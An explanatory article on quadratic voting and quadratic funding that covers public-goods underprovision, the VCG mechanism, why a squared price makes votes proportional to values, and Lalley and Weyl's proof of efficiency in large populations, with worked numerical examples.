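# Quadratic voting and quadratic funding: how they work, when they are efficient, and when they fail

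## Why voting and voluntary giving misjudge shared goods

Quadratic voting and quadratic funding are rules for making group decisions. Quadratic voting settles choices between options, such as whether to build a bridge. Quadratic funding divides a sponsor's money among projects that members of the public have also given to. Both are named after the square in the formula that links what people pay to the influence they get. Economists designed them to correct faults in majority voting, which ignores how much an outcome matters to each voter, and in voluntary giving, which raises too little money for things that many people share.

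Economists call such shared things public goods. They benefit many people at once, and their providers cannot easily exclude those who do not pay. A street lamp, for example, lights the way for everyone who walks past it, including people who did not help pay for it. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory its modern form in 1954, though he traced it back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. He defined a public good as one that each person can enjoy without reducing anyone else's enjoyment of it. The 1954 paper gave no examples, but Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, recounts that Samuelson supplied some a year later, probably in answer to critics. He classed bread as a private good, and an outdoor circus and national defence as public ones. The critics also objected that roads, hospitals and libraries become crowded, and Samuelson agreed that most of what governments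 provide lies between the two extremes.

### Value and efficiency

A person's value for an outcome is the most they would pay to get it instead of the alternative, and it is negative if they prefer the alternative. Suppose ten neighbours must decide whether to close their lane to cars. Six of them would each pay $10 to close it. The other four drive to work and would each pay $50 to keep it open, so their values for closing it are minus $50. An outcome is efficient when it maximises the sum of everyone's benefits, measured in money, minus costs. The ten values for closing the lane sum to minus $140, so the efficient outcome is to keep it open, but a majority vote would close it, six to four.

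This arithmetic treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Economists call this assumption quasi-linear utility, meaning that a person's welfare is the money value of the outcome plus the money they hold. A driver who values keeping the lane open at $50 and pays $20 for it comes out $30 ahead, whether rich or poor. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, give an example that the assumption rules out. A voter would pay $22 to get option B instead of C, and $32 to get A instead of B, but only $50, not $54, to get A instead of C. After paying the $22, the voter is poorer and so less willing to spend on the second step. Such effects are small when the sums are small relative to a person's income, but they can be large when someone's home or livelihood is at stake.

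Efficiency also doesn't depend on who gains or loses. Tideman and Tullock point out that a plan to demolish one person's house for a park is efficient whenever the neighbours gain more than the occupant loses, even if nobody compensates the occupant. They expected communities to guard against such plans with constitutional limits on what people may propose.

### What voluntary giving leaves out

Most public goods come in larger or smaller amounts, so a group must also decide how much to provide. A loaf of bread feeds one buyer, who compares its price with its value to them, but a unit of a public good serves everyone, so its total value is the sum of its value to each person. Samuelson's condition for the efficient level is therefore that the marginal benefits (what one more unit would be worth to each person affected) add up to the marginal cost (what that unit costs). If the unit is a dollar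 of spending, the marginal cost is one dollar, so the marginal benefits must sum to 1.

Suppose F dollars of street lighting are worth 20√F dollars to each of the ten neighbours, so each extra dollar helps a little less than the one before. At spending level F, the next dollar is worth 10/√F dollars to each neighbour and 100/√F dollars to all ten together. This combined value falls to $1 when F is $10,000. The lighting is then worth $20,000 in total, and the net benefit is $10,000.

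If the neighbours rely on voluntary gifts, each compares the cost of another dollar with their own benefit alone. They stop giving when 10/√F equals 1, which happens at $100, even though one more dollar would bring them $10 of benefit in total. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, show that voluntary giving generally stops where each giver's own marginal benefit equals 1. With N identical people, the summed marginal benefit is therefore N, when it should be 1. The budget can fall short by an even larger factor. Here the neighbours raise a hundredth of the efficient amount and get a net benefit of only $1,900.

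Promising to give more does not solve the problem, because each of the ten neighbours still gains by breaking the promise. Suppose all ten agree to give $1,000 each, and nine have paid. If the tenth keeps the money, the budget falls from $10,000 to $9,000, and that neighbour saves $1,000 but loses only about $103 worth of light. This is called free-riding, which means giving too little to a public good because most of the benefit goes to others.

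When people differ, only those with the highest marginal benefit give anything, and everyone else relies on them. In the general model of *On the private provision of public goods*, a small redistribution of wealth among contributors does not change the total they provide. These results assume that people care about their own gifts only because of what the gifts add to the total. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) shows that this assumption leads to untenable conclusions and calls for reexamining why people give. The factor of N is best read as a benchmark for purely self-interested givers, and real donors may well do better.

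Matching schemes are the usual practical remedy. In 2018, for example, New York City was matching small campaign gifts six to one, so each dollar given became seven. At that rate the ten neighbours would stop at $4,900, much closer to the efficient level of $10,000. But a fixed ratio suits only one size of group. To reach the efficient level, each dollar would have to become ten for the ten neighbours, and 5,000 in a town of 5,000 identical residents. Buterin and colleagues conclude that a fixed match changes the scale of the underfunding but does not remove it.

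### What majority voting leaves out

Taxes solve free-riding because nobody can opt out of paying. The group must still choose how much to spend, and majority voting introduces a different error. Suppose the ten neighbours split the cost of lighting equally, so each pays ten cents of every dollar. Each wants spending to rise until the next dollar is worth only ten cents to them. If they vote on one amount against another, the amount the median neighbour wants (the one in the middle when all ten are ordered by how much they want to spend) beats every alternative. But the efficient amount depends on the sum of their marginal benefits, and therefore on the mean rather than the median.

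Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, showed that majority voting supplies the efficient amount of a public good when voters pay equal shares of the tax and their marginal valuations are symmetrically distributed. Bergstrom (1981), in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, showed that majority voting is inefficient when incomes are skewed, as they usually are, even if everyone has the same tastes and tax share.

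The lane example shows that the error can go in either direction. In every row of the table, F dollars of lighting are worth a total of 200√F to the ten neighbours, so the efficient budget and the maximum net benefit are both $10,000. The rows differ only in how the total benefit is divided among the neighbours.

| How the benefit is spread | Voluntary giving | Majority vote, equal taxes |
|---|---|---|
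| All ten value lighting at 20√F | $100 spent, net benefit $1,900 | $10,000 spent, net benefit $10,000 |
| Eight at 10√F, two at 60√F | $900 spent, net benefit $5,100 | $2,500 spent, net benefit $7,500 |
| Eight at 24√F, two at 4√F | $144 spent, net benefit $2,256 | $14,400 spent, net benefit $9,600 |

Voting does better than voluntary giving in every row of the table, and Buterin and colleagues think this is probably why most developed countries decide on public goods democratically. They say voting fails worst for goods that matter to a small community, or whose value few people yet understand. For example, if a whole city votes on lighting for one lane, the median voter gains nothing from it, so the lighting isn't funded.

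### Earlier remedies

An organiser who knew how much everyone valued a shared good could add up those values. But it is hard to get people to state their values honestly, and Samuelson thought it impossible. Under any scheme that relied on honest reporting, he wrote, "any one person can hope to snatch some selfish benefit". In *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, Tideman and Plassmann (2016) trace the solution to the single principle of charging each person the cost that their choice imposes on everyone else.

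William Vickrey applied the principle to auctions in 1961. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is the item's value to the person who would otherwise have won it. Nobody gains by bidding anything other than their true value. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to public decisions in the early 1970s, and economists now call the result the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG.

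Tideman and Tullock explain it with three voters. Voters 1 and 3 say that option A is worth $30 and $40 to them, and voter 2 says that B is worth $60. A wins by $70 to $60. Each voter whose presence changed the result pays the net loss to the others. Without voter 1, B would have won by $60 to $40, so voter 1 pays $20. Similarly, voter 3 pays $30, and voter 2 pays nothing. Lying does not help. If voter 1 understates the $30 by less than $10, the payment stays at $20. If voter 1 understates it by more than $10, B wins, and voter 1 has given up a $30 benefit to save $20. If voter 2 exaggerates enough to win, voter 2 pays $70 for something worth $60.

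The mechanism breaks down when voters coordinate. If voters 1 and 3 each claim that A is worth $1,000, A would win on either claim alone, so neither voter changes the result individually and neither pays anything. This works even if A is worth only a dollar to each of them. Tideman and Tullock recognised the danger but suspected that their process was less vulnerable to it than most voting methods. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) judge VCG extremely sensitive to collusion by even a very small group, and the two-person example supports this for yes-or-no choices.

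VCG has other drawbacks. The organiser cannot return the payments to the voters without distorting their incentives, and *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes* adds that the charges can bankrupt some participants. Less money is wasted in a large group. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if Americans set the annual federal budget this way, the special charges would total about $2,000. In 1979 Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, found that an organiser could return all the money by charging people for the harm they could expect to cause instead of the harm they actually caused, but the organiser then had to know what voters believed about one another.

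The idea of pricing influence quadratically was first proposed for decisions about how much of a public good to provide. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, credit the proposal to Groves and John Ledyard in 1977. Ledyard and Groves (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, restate their result that the outcome is efficient if people take market prices as given and each chooses the best report for themselves given what the others report. That second condition in effect requires people to know a great deal about each other. The scheme could also leave some participants worse off than if they had stayed out. *Are Groves -- Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?* (1983) accepted that the efficient equilibrium exists, but used an example to question whether a large population could ever reach it.

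In a 1979 working paper, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser replaced money with points. The government proposes quantities of several public goods and gives every citizen the same number of points. Citizens spend points to push each quantity up or down, and the size of the push is the square root of the points spent. With 100 points, a citizen can move one quantity by 10 units, or one by 6 and another by 8, since 36 and 64 make 100. The government adjusts its proposal and citizens spend points again, until the pushes cancel out. The square root matters because under ordinary point voting, where influence is proportional to points spent, people nearly always do best to spend all their points on one issue.

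This scheme needed repeated rounds and several simultaneous decisions, all about quantities. Tideman and Plassmann add that its result is efficient in points, which matches efficiency in dollars only if a point is worth the same number of dollars to everyone. Groups also seldom vote directly on quantities, and mostly choose between candidates or vote yes or no on a proposal.

In 2012 the economist E. Glen Weyl proposed a rule for such choices, now known as quadratic voting. Each person buys any number of votes for or against a proposal and pays the square of that number, and the side with more votes wins. Somebody must still decide in advance what the group will vote on. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl removed that requirement in 2018 with quadratic funding. Anyone may propose a project, and each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the individual gifts to it.

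## How quadratic voting works and why the price is a square

Suppose a town uses quadratic voting to decide whether to build a park. Each resident may buy any number of votes for or against the proposal, including fractions of a vote, and pays the square of that number. The proposal passes if the votes for it exceed the votes against it, and either way the organiser returns all the money to the voters. People can pay in dollars or in voice credits, an artificial currency that they can spend only on votes. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extends the squared price to choices among several alternatives.

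| Votes bought | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1 | $4 | $9 | $16 | $25 |
| Marginal cost (cost of the last vote) | $1 | $3 | $5 | $7 | $9 |

Each vote costs $2 more than the one before. When people can buy fractions of a vote, the marginal cost at v votes is 2v dollars per vote. A resident who holds four votes therefore buys a little more influence at $8 per vote, twice the rate for a resident who holds two.

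In the version that Lalley and Weyl analyse, each voter's refund is the total of the other voters' payments divided by N − 1, where N is the number of voters. Each payment depends only on the payer's own votes, so nobody can raise their own refund by voting differently, and the refund does not affect how many votes they buy. Tideman and Plassmann explain that refunds would distort incentives under VCG because one voter's report can change whether another has to pay.

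In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) describe a simpler refund, where the organiser divides the whole sum equally. If 1,000 residents pay $10,000 in total, each gets $10 back, and someone who spent $9 on three votes ends up $1 ahead. Each voter recovers a thousandth of their own payment, which makes votes slightly cheaper. The discount is the same for everyone, so it favours neither side.

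### How many votes a person buys

A vote is worth buying only for its chance of changing the result. Marginal pivotality is how much one extra vote raises the chance that the voter's side wins. Suppose the park is worth $1,000 to one resident, and each extra vote raises the chance of getting it by one percentage point. An extra vote is then worth $10 to her, so she buys votes until the marginal cost, 2v, reaches $10 at five votes. A neighbour who values the park at $200 gains only $2 from each extra vote and stops at one. She values the park five times as much as he does and buys five times as many votes.

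The same reasoning works for any value u and any marginal pivotality p. The marginal benefit of a vote is p × u and the marginal cost is 2v, so the voter buys

v = (p/2) × u

votes, where a negative number means votes against. If p is the same for everyone, the vote total is p/2 times the sum of all the values. It is positive exactly when that sum is positive, so the proposal passes exactly when passing it is efficient. The organiser does not need to know p or anyone's value. Someone who spends $256 on 16 votes has not revealed that the park is worth $256 to them, only that it is worth twice as much to them as to someone who buys eight.

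Lalley and Weyl call this a price-taking argument because each voter treats the cost of influence as fixed, much as a shopper treats the price of bread. They credit the assumption to work on point voting by Dennis Mueller in 1973 and Charles Laine in 1977. The case for it is that a vote matters only when the result is nearly tied, and one voter among many can barely change the chance of a near-tie. But equal pivotality is so far only an assumption, and Lalley and Weyl warn that it is not exactly true when every voter responds as well as possible to the others.

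### Two worked examples

Suppose a proposal would give three people $10 each and cost a fourth person $35. All four believe that an extra vote raises their chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so each buys 0.1 votes per dollar of value. The three supporters each buy one vote for $1, and the opponent buys 3.5 votes for $12.25. The proposal fails by 3.5 votes to 3. This outcome is efficient because the proposal would have cost the opponent $5 more than it gave the supporters in total. Majority rule would have passed the proposal three to one.

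The refunds partly compensate the losing side. Each supporter gets back $4.75, a third of what the other three people paid, and so finishes $3.75 ahead despite losing the vote. The opponent gets back $1 and so pays a net $11.25 to avoid a $35 loss.

Majority rule can also block a proposal that should pass. In an example from Posner and Weyl, a project brings ten people $1,600 each but costs ten others $800 each and another ten $400 each. The gains exceed the losses by $4,000, but the project would lose a majority vote by 20 to 10. With a marginal pivotality of one in a hundred, the people in the three groups buy eight, four and two votes each, and the project passes by 80 votes to 60. Everyone receives a refund of $28. Those who lose $800 spent $16 on votes, so they end up $788 worse off even though the decision is efficient.

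Posner and Weyl apply the same arithmetic to Proposition 8, the ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California in 2008 with 52% of the vote. They suppose that most supporters and opponents cancelled each other out, leaving 8% of voters who would each have paid $6,000 for the ban and about 4% who would each have paid $20,000 to stop it. If a vote changes the chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, these supporters buy three votes each and the opponents buy ten. For every hundred voters, the supporters cast 24 votes and the opponents cast 40, so the ban fails. The dollar figures are guesses, and the result depends on them. The assumed effect of a vote on the chance of winning is also a guess, but changing it would change both sides' votes in the same proportion and leave the winner the same.

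### What happens at other prices

A flat price, the most obvious way to sell votes, can let a project pass even when its opponents lose more than its supporters gain. Posner and Weyl imagine votes at $1 each, with every vote raising the chance of winning by one percentage point. Someone who gains $1,000 from the project gets $10 of expected benefit from each vote and buys many, while someone who loses $50 gets 50 cents per vote and buys none. Thirty such opponents would lose $1,500 between them, more than the supporter gains, but the project would pass because none of them would buy a vote.

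With a rising price, people with small stakes buy a little, because the first fraction of a vote is almost free. The exponent determines how strongly votes respond to value. If v votes cost v^k, the marginal cost is k × v^(k − 1). Setting this equal to p × u makes votes proportional to u^(1/(k − 1)). Votes are therefore proportional to value when the price is a square (k = 2), to the square root of value when it is a cube (k = 3), and to the square of value when k = 1.5.

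In the earlier example, three supporters gain $10 each. Under a cubic price, the opponent who loses $35 buys only 1.87 times as many votes as one supporter (the square root of 3.5), so the proposal wrongly passes. If the opponent loses only $25, the proposal ought to pass, but with an exponent of 1.5 the opponent buys 6.25 times as many votes as one supporter and wrongly blocks it. The table counts the opponent's votes as multiples of one supporter's, so the opponent needs more than 3 to win.

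| Price of v votes | Opponent's votes, $25 loss (should pass) | Opponent's votes, $35 loss (should fail) | Loss above which the opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| v to the power 1.5 | 6.25 | 12.25 | $17.32 |
| v squared | 2.5 | 3.5 | $30 |
| v cubed | 1.58 | 1.87 | $90 |

The threshold equals the three supporters' total gain of $30 only when the price is a square. As the exponent falls towards 1, the threshold falls towards $10, and the person with the largest stake decides. As the exponent grows without limit, so does the threshold, because everyone's vote purchases approach the same number and the result approaches majority rule. Lalley and Weyl therefore describe the square as an intermediate point between dictatorship and majority rule.

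Lalley and Weyl also prove that if voters are price-takers, only the square, or a fixed multiple of it, gives the efficient result for every number of voters, every set of values and every level of pivotality. Their proof constructs a failure for any other price. Suppose that under some other price, a person with twice the value buys 2.2 times as many votes. If a proposal gives 21 people $10 each and costs ten people $20 each, the gains are $210 and the losses $200, so it should pass. But if the supporters buy one vote each, the opponents buy 22 in total and defeat it. Now suppose that a person with twice the value buys only 1.8 times as many votes. A proposal that gives 19 people $10 each and costs ten people $20 each should fail, but it passes by 19 votes to 18. To rule out every such case, votes must be exactly proportional to value, which requires a marginal cost that rises in proportion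 to the number of votes bought.

The square also follows from the principle behind VCG, that people should pay the cost their choice imposes on others. Suppose a voter declares $10 of support for a proposal. The net opposition from everyone else is equally likely to be any amount near zero, with a 1% chance of falling in each one-dollar range. The declaration changes the result only if that opposition is between $0 and $10, which has a 10% chance. The others then lose $5 on average, so the expected harm is 50 cents. Declaring $20 doubles the chance to 20% and the average loss to $10, so the expected harm is $2, four times as much.

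Tideman and Plassmann use this reasoning to connect quadratic voting with the 1979 schemes that charged people for the harm they could expect to cause. The organiser of such a scheme had to know the 1% figure to set the charge, but quadratic voting doesn't require it, because charging any multiple of the square of the number of votes keeps votes proportional to values.

### Other prices in large populations

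The uniqueness result uses a strict test, under which a price fails if it leads to the wrong decision in even one group of voters. Eguia and Xefteris (2021), in *Implementation by Vote-Buying Mechanisms*, use a more lenient test. They draw voters from a fixed distribution of values and wealth, and a price passes if, for almost every such distribution, the probability of the right decision approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

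Some prices other than the square pass this test. As the population grows, one vote becomes less likely to matter, so each person buys a smaller fraction of a vote. The price of larger numbers of votes then stops affecting anyone's choice. If v votes cost v² + v³ dollars, ten votes cost $1,100, which is 11 times the squared price, but a hundredth of a vote costs only 1% more than the squared price. In a large enough population, people respond to the two prices in nearly the same way.

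Eguia and Xefteris express this through the elasticity of the price, which is roughly the percentage by which the cost rises when the number of votes rises by 1%. For a price of v to the power k, the elasticity is always k. For v² + v³, it approaches 2 as v approaches zero. They prove that any well-behaved price whose elasticity approaches 2 near zero leads to efficient decisions in large populations if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. In their model, the vote total changes the probability of each outcome smoothly, and they show, rather than assume, that the ratio between any two voters' pivotalities approaches 1 as the population grows.

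Their own example is a formula built from a cosine and a logarithm, whose marginal cost is not a straight line. They test it on a population in which a quarter of voters gain about $10 each from a proposal and the rest lose about $1 each, so passing it is efficient. With 10,000 voters or more, the squared price gives the efficient result more than 99.9% of the time, the cosine formula more than 99.5%, and majority rule less than 0.01%.

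Cubic prices and prices with an exponent of 1.5 still fail, because their elasticities near zero are 3 and 1.5. Under a price with elasticity k near zero, a large population chooses the side with the larger sum of values raised to the power 1/(k − 1), as in the four-person example. This does not produce the wrong result in every vote. When a quarter of voters gain $10 each and the rest lose $1 each, the supporters win at any exponent below about 3.1, which includes the cubic price. If each supporter gains only $5, average gains of $1.25 per person still exceed average losses of 75 cents, but under a cubic price each supporter buys only 2.24 times as many votes as an opponent. The opponents are three times as numerous, so they defeat the proposal however large the population is.

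## The proof that quadratic voting is efficient in large populations

The argument for the squared price assumes that all voters are equally pivotal, meaning that each has the same chance of changing the result. Nothing guarantees this, because each voter's chance depends on how many votes everyone else buys, and everyone else faces the same decision. Lalley and Weyl treat the vote as a game and work out its equilibria (sets of strategies in which no voter can gain by changing only their own) when the number of voters, N, is large. They find that pivotality is nearly equal for almost everyone. When one side is ahead, it can be far higher for a few extreme voters, but such voters very rarely exist. The expected loss from wrong decisions still shrinks to zero as N grows.

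### The model

Every voter draws a value for the proposal, positive or negative, independently from the same probability distribution. Voters know the distribution and their own value, but not anyone else's. Economists call an equilibrium under this kind of partial knowledge Bayes-Nash. Because the draws are independent, residents learn nothing about their neighbours' values from their own, so a supporter and an opponent of the park expect the same behaviour from everyone else. Their expectations would differ if they were also unsure about the distribution.

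Lalley and Weyl consider equilibria in which any two people with the same value buy the same number of votes. A general theorem by the economist Philip Reny guarantees that at least one such equilibrium exists. Lalley and Weyl conjecture that there is essentially only one when N is large.

The distribution has a lowest and a highest value, and its density stays above zero up to both ends. These limits cap how many votes anyone would buy, since nobody pays more than the result is worth to them. A resident who would pay at most $100 to stop the park never buys more than ten votes. Because the density is positive at the ends, some people in a large population have values very close to the limits, and the equilibrium can depend on them. If the density fell to zero at the ends, the same methods would work but the equilibrium would be different.

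The model also smooths the outcome, so that the result changes gradually while the vote total lies between −δ and δ, rather than flipping at zero, and is final outside that band. The smoothing makes the mathematics easier. It also has a practical interpretation, since a very close result may lead to a recount or force the winners to bring some of the losers into a coalition. In a working paper from February 2015, Lalley and Weyl give the court-supervised recounts of the 2000 US presidential election as an example. They conjecture that their results also hold for a sudden flip at zero, but they could not prove it.

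Their measure of performance, expected inefficiency, is the average share of what is at stake that the group loses by deciding wrongly. The formula is

expected inefficiency = 1/2 − E[U × Ψ(V)] / (2 × E|U|)

where U is the sum of everyone's values, V is the vote total, and Ψ(V) is the outcome on a scale from −1 (the proposal fails) to 1 (it passes). E stands for the average over all the populations that the distribution could produce. The measure is 0 if the group always decides correctly, 1 if it always decides wrongly, and one half if it tosses a coin. A mistake counts in proportion to the sum of values, so errors in nearly even contests cost little.

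In the paper, a voter gains u if the proposal passes and loses u if it fails, so u is half of what that voter would pay to change the result. The figures below use the full amount, 2u.

### When the two sides balance

Suppose first that the average value is exactly zero. For most proposals this would be a coincidence, but Lalley and Weyl suggest it may happen in elections, where rival candidates adjust their platforms until they divide the population about evenly.

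They prove that everyone then buys votes almost in proportion to value, with a percentage error that shrinks to zero as N grows. If σ is the standard deviation of values (a measure of their spread), the number of votes per dollar of value is approximately

1 / (√σ × (8π(N − 1))^(1/4))

When σ is $1, this is about 0.14 in a population of 101 and 0.045 in a population of 10,001. The theorem as printed has this constant. The proof ends with a constant √2 times larger, which applies to the paper's halved values and is equivalent once values are measured in full.

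The fourth root arises because the number of votes people buy depends on the chance of a near-tie, which in turn depends on how many votes they buy. Let b be the number of votes bought per dollar of value. Votes for and against partly cancel, so the vote total typically lands within about b × σ × √N of zero. The wider this spread, the smaller the chance of a near-tie in which one vote matters, so pivotality is proportional to 1/(b√N). Since b is half the pivotality, b² is proportional to 1/√N, and b to N^(−1/4). If people bought more votes than this, near-ties would be rarer and everyone would want to buy fewer.

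Suppose the 10,001 residents of a town value the park at amounts spread evenly from −$200 to $200. Someone who values it at $100 buys about 0.42 votes for 17 cents. One more vote would raise the chance of getting the park by about 0.8 percentage points. In a town of 101 residents, the same person would buy 1.3 votes for $1.73. Multiplying the population by a hundred therefore cuts each person's votes only to about a third.

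Voters do not buy votes in exact proportion to their values, partly because a large buyer's own votes push the total away from a tie, so the last vote they buy matters slightly less. If the total followed an exact bell curve, someone whose value was ten standard deviations from zero would buy about 5% too few votes in a population of 1,000, and this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the population N grows. Such small departures could add up and tilt the result towards one side even though the average value is zero. Lalley and Weyl prove that any tilt becomes negligible compared with the random variation in the vote total.

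### When one side is ahead

Now suppose the same 10,001 residents have values spread evenly from −$100 to $300. The average is $100, so the park is worth about $1 million to the town and should almost certainly go ahead.

Equal pivotality cannot hold here if the band around zero is narrow. If everyone bought votes in proportion to their values, the supporters' lead would be large compared with the random variation in the total, so a near-tie would almost never happen. Each vote would then be worth almost nothing, and people would buy almost none. But then the vote total would be so close to zero that an opponent could defeat the park for a few cents, and many would.

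The equilibrium lies between these two cases. The supporters' lead settles where overturning it would cost the most intense opponent almost exactly what stopping the park is worth to them. In this example, that opponent would pay up to $100, which buys ten votes, so the lead is about ten votes. Nobody else finds it worthwhile to overturn the result, and buying only some of the ten votes would shrink the lead but still let the park pass. Opponents therefore buy either a tiny fraction of a vote or about ten votes.

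Lalley and Weyl call those who buy the large amount extremists and everyone else moderates. Moderates still buy votes in proportion to their values, but so few that all of them together produce a lead of only ten. Each buys roughly

10 × (own value / average value) / N

votes. Someone who values the park at $100 buys about a thousandth of a vote and pays a millionth of a dollar. The table applies the limiting formulas to the two towns of 10,001 residents, whose values have the same spread and differ only in their average.

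| | Average value $0 | Average value $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes bought by someone with a value of $100 | 0.42 | 0.001 |
| Amount that person pays | 17 cents | 0.0001 cents |
| Gain in the chance of winning from one more vote | 0.8 points | 0.002 points |
| Vote total | typically within about 48 of zero | close to 10 |

Even these tiny purchases require some chance of a near-tie, and in the second town that chance comes almost entirely from the possible existence of an extremist. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl 2015) gives this as the reason extremists must appear: without them, pivotality would vanish so quickly that anyone could buy the whole election. One more vote is worth about 20 percentage points to the extremist, roughly 10,000 times as much as to a moderate, and this is where the assumption of equal pivotality fails most badly.

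Extremists are nevertheless very rare. In the example, an opponent is an extremist only if their value is within about four millionths of a dollar of −$100. The chance that a given resident falls in this range is about one in 100 million, or 1/N², so the chance that the town contains any extremist is about one in 10,000, or 1/N. When one appears, the town loses a park worth about $1 million. Because this is so unlikely, the expected inefficiency is only about 0.01%, and it falls further as the population grows.

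An equilibrium with extremists requires the outcome to change sharply enough around zero. If the band is very wide, pushing the total across it costs too much for even the most intense opponent, and the total settles near the band's upper edge without extremists. In the example, a band extending less than five votes either side of zero is narrow enough to guarantee extremists, because crossing it would take fewer than ten votes and so cost less than $100. Lalley and Weyl prove that expected inefficiency goes to zero with or without extremists.

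Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that real people would behave this way, because the equilibrium is so complex and refined. They think social and psychological forces are more likely to determine most of how people vote. Their objection is strongest when one side is ahead. In the balanced town, people need only a rough sense of how much a vote matters, since an error that everyone shares doesn't change the winner. In the other town, residents must care about millionths of a dollar, and supporters must rely on opponents to calculate whether ten votes are worth $100. The calculation also assumes that opponents act alone. Two of them working together could get the same ten votes for $50 by buying five each.

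### How the proof works

Nobody knows in advance how people vote in equilibrium, so Lalley and Weyl must establish the equilibrium's features one at a time. They begin with the condition that each person's marginal cost equals their marginal benefit. They then compare two voters and show that the one who places a higher value on the proposal always buys more votes for it, or fewer against it.

Lalley and Weyl next show that pivotality is nearly the same for any two voters whose values are not close to zero or to either limit. They sort the possible values into groups. A voter in group A averages the chance of a near-tie over all populations with at least one member of A, and a voter in group B does the same for populations with at least one member of B. A large population almost certainly contains both groups in close to the expected proportions, so the two voters average over nearly the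 same populations with nearly the same weights and get nearly the same pivotality.

Probability theory implies that the sum of many independent random amounts rarely stays within a narrow band unless the amounts are small. A voter buys many votes only if those votes have a good chance of bringing the total into the band where the outcome changes. So if anyone buys many votes, ordinary voters must each buy very few, at most a number of order 1/√N. Lalley and Weyl use this to show that only voters whose values are within a distance of order N^(−3/2) of the lowest or highest value can buy many votes. For all other voters, the number of votes bought rises smoothly with value and is nearly proportional to it.

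The proof must also show that people buy some minimum number of votes. Suppose that everyone bought far less than 1/N votes, except perhaps a few people at the limits, if any exist. The vote total would then often be close to zero, and an ordinary voter would always gain by buying a little more, because the first fraction of a vote costs almost nothing.

When the average value is positive, the vote total can settle only at the level where the most intense opponent would break even by overturning it. If the total were lower, a range of opponents would gain by overturning it, and a large population would contain many of them, so the total could not stay there. If it were higher, nobody would try to overturn it. The chance of a near-tie would then be exponentially small by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random amounts is likely to stray from its average. Purchases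 would also be exponentially small, which contradicts the minimum.

The same reasoning gives the number of extremists. Ordinary voters buy about 1/N votes each, so their pivotality must also be of order 1/N. Nearly all of this pivotality comes from populations with exactly one extremist, so the probability of such a population must be of order 1/N.

The balanced case needs a different argument, because there are no extremists and the result depends on small errors. Lalley and Weyl use an Edgeworth expansion, a series of corrections to the bell curve, to estimate the chance of a near-tie precisely. Suppose the average vote total were well above zero even though the average value is zero. An opponent's votes would then move the total towards a tie and a supporter's would move it away, so opponents would be slightly more likely to be pivotal and would buy slightly more votes per dollar of value.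 This would pull the average back down, contradicting the assumption.

### How fast the inefficiency shrinks

The two theorems establish that expected inefficiency goes to zero, whether or not the average value is zero. Lalley and Weyl have only partly determined how quickly this happens.

When the average value is not zero and extremists exist, the rate is 1/N, because wrong decisions occur almost only when an extremist appears. The February 2015 working paper states this as a corollary. It also reports a heuristic estimate by Weyl that inefficiency is approximately

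(largest value on the losing side / average value) / N

which gives one in 10,000 for the town whose values range from −$100 to $300.

For the balanced case, Lalley and Weyl only conjecture a rate of 1/N. Their proposed formula for expected inefficiency is the squared skewness of the values divided by 16N. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, so it is zero for the town whose values range evenly from −$200 to $200, and large when a small minority has much more at stake than everyone else. With a skewness of 2, expected inefficiency would be about 0.25% in a population of 100 and 0.0025% in a population of 10,000.

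Lalley and Weyl made stronger claims in the abstracts of earlier versions. In February 2015 they described inefficiency as "generically decaying as 1/N", and they used nearly the same words in another working paper's abstract, after saying that they "rigorously prove" convergence. "Generically" excludes the special case in which the average is exactly zero, so the wording is consistent with what they had proved, but a reader could easily miss the exception. In the January 2018 abstract they dropped the rate and claimed only that quadratic voting is efficient in the limit.

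Both rates depend on values having fixed limits. Income and wealth have long upper tails, and the amounts people would pay to change a decision may have one too. Weyl uses heuristic approximations to study distributions where the chance of a value beyond x falls in proportion to x^(−a). If the average value is not zero and the losing side has such a tail, inefficiency shrinks roughly as N^(−(a − 1)/(a + 1)). The February 2015 paper treats a = 3 as a reasonable approximation to the US income distribution, which makes the rate 1/√N. A hundred times as many voters would then reduce inefficiency only tenfold. Inefficiency could be several percent even with many thousands of voters, though it would become negligible with millions.

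### Populations of realistic size

Theorems about large populations do not establish how efficient quadratic voting would be in a committee or a small town. Weyl, who later studied finite populations with Bharat Chandar, applied the estimated rates to Proposition 8, California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage. These calculations assume that the outcome flips abruptly when the vote total crosses zero, rather than changing smoothly.

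A preliminary draft by Lalley and Weyl from February 2014 gives rough figures for such an exercise. Voters in same-sex couple households, 0.7% of the population, would each pay $100,000 to stop the ban, and the other 3.3% who were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender would each pay $20,000. Averaged over all Californian voters, this is $1,360 per voter against the ban. Everyone else values getting their preferred outcome at $5,000 on average. In this group, supporters of the ban outnumber opponents by 8% of the whole electorate, which adds $400 per voter in favour of the ban. The ban therefore causes an average net loss of $960 per voter.

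Weyl first adjusted the share of other voters who supported same-sex marriage until the average value was zero. The constant in the conjectured formula is then about 4.5, which corresponds to a skewness of about 8.5 and reflects the small minority with very large stakes. Expected inefficiency is 4.5% in a community of 101 people and 0.0045% in a city of 100,001. All of this inefficiency comes from quadratic voting defeating same-sex marriage too often, though majority voting would defeat it almost every time.

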